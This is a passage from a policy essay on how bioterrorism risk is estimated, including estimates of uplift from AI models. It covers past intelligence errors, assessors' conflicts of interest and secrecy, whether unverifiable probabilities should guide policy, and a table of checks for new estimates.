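Official warnings have often overstated the threat. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Background on Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) says that assessments had usually concentrated on worst cases and paid little attention to what adversaries could do or wanted to do. Later that year, a commission set up by Congress warned that terrorists would more likely than not use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere by the end of 2013. No such attack is publicly known, apart from small incidents such as letters containing ricin. In 2002, American intelligence agencies had high confidence that Iraq possessed biological weapons, but inspectors found none after the invasion.

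Intelligence services have also missed real programmes. The Soviet Union ran a huge one after signing the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, and Western governments learned its scale only when a senior scientist defected in 1989. Iraq admitted to its pre-1991 programme only after four years of UN inspections. Aum Shinrikyo worked on biological weapons for years while police and foreign intelligence services paid it little attention.

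Analysts who had once underestimated Iraq had a reason to assume the worst in 2002, and correcting for that mistake may have contributed to their overestimate. Assessors will probably set the number of secret attempts too low if they remember only the false alarms, and too high if they remember only the missed programmes. They can't work out which mistake they are making from the absence of attacks because, as the National Academies' *Chemical Terrorism* (2024) points out, whether attacks happen is not direct evidence of whether intelligence agencies are finding the threats.

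### Interests and secrecy

Battelle carried out the department's first assessment, and according to the National Academies, most of the experts who supplied the probabilities worked there too. AI companies have even more control over their assessments, since they often choose the tests, run them and decide what the results mean. A company that wants to release a model benefits from a low estimate, but it may also benefit from a high one if alarming claims make the model look powerful or lead to rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow.

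Outsiders have interests too. Biodefence contractors and research groups that study catastrophic risk can raise money more easily when people are worried, while scientists whose experiments might face restrictions have a reason to be reassuring. Fouchier was assessing his own laboratory, and Klotz worked with an arms control group. DHS noted that the chair of the review committee had been promoting his own decision model at conferences. These interests are a good reason to have people with different ones check the figures, though they don't show that anyone's figures are wrong.

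Secrecy makes checking harder. DHS originally classified its 2006 report as secret. The committee could read the report but still couldn't reproduce the results, because the report left out the number the analysts had divided them by. *Addressing Bioterrorism in a Changing Scientific and Security Context* (Berger, Moss and Shaw, 2023) describes a workshop whose outcomes are in a classified document. Some of this secrecy is necessary, but an assessor can usually publish the structure of a model, the ranges for inputs such as intent, and the effect of changing each input. Independent reviewers with security clearances can check the rest if they can run the model themselves and publish their conclusions.

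### Whether unverifiable probabilities should guide policy

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), argue that governments shouldn't base policy on estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity. A probability can come from the frequency of similar past events, a well-tested theory or someone's judgement. They argue that human extinction caused by AI has no similar past events and no such theory, and that nobody has shown skill at judging such rare events. If one forecaster always says 1% and another always says 0.01%, both can look right for decades. A government that uses either number to justify restricting people's freedom can't give them a reason they could check.

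Bioterrorism is a less extreme case, because there are records of past plots and researchers have tested some of the steps. But the clearest test of forecasters so far supports Narayanan and Kapoor's caution. Forecasters predicting the results of the 2025 laboratory trial overestimated the success of novices with language models by a factor of five, and their estimates of how many people would attempt an attack deserve even less trust.

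One reply is that governments can't avoid the judgement by refusing to state a number, because an official who spends nothing on a threat is assuming it is small, and one who bans a tool is assuming it is large. Another is that a break-even calculation often needs only a rough probability.

These replies justify using uncertain estimates to set research priorities or choose inexpensive precautions. They are less convincing as arguments for a ban or another costly restriction that is worthwhile only if one disputed number is right. Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates.

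### Eight checks for a new estimate

| Fault | Sign that betrays it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The assessor treats attackers' choices as chance | The probability of an attempt stays the same whatever the defences | Estimate attempts separately for each policy, including attackers who switch to another tool |
| The result is only relative | The report gives ranks, shares or ratios but no yearly probability or expected deaths | Report the baseline and the added risk, with ranges |
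| The model is more detailed than the evidence | Most inputs have no source except expert opinion | Merge steps until each has some evidence, and see whether the answer changes |
| Linked barriers count as independent | A long list of moderate obstacles leads to a tiny probability | Ask what could defeat several barriers at once, and compare the result with real failures |
| The comparison is missing or shifts | The report says "no significant increase" without saying over what | State the risk added to today's tools and to a fixed starting date |
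| Nothing could prove the forecast wrong | It has no date, no defined event or no probability | Add related questions that will have answers within a year or two |
| The assessor gains from the answer | The same organisation built the tool, chose the experts and judged the result | Have outsiders with different interests repeat the main steps and publish what they find |
| Nobody outside can check the result | Readers, or even cleared reviewers, can't recalculate the main figure | Publish the model and its harmless inputs, and let cleared reviewers run the rest |
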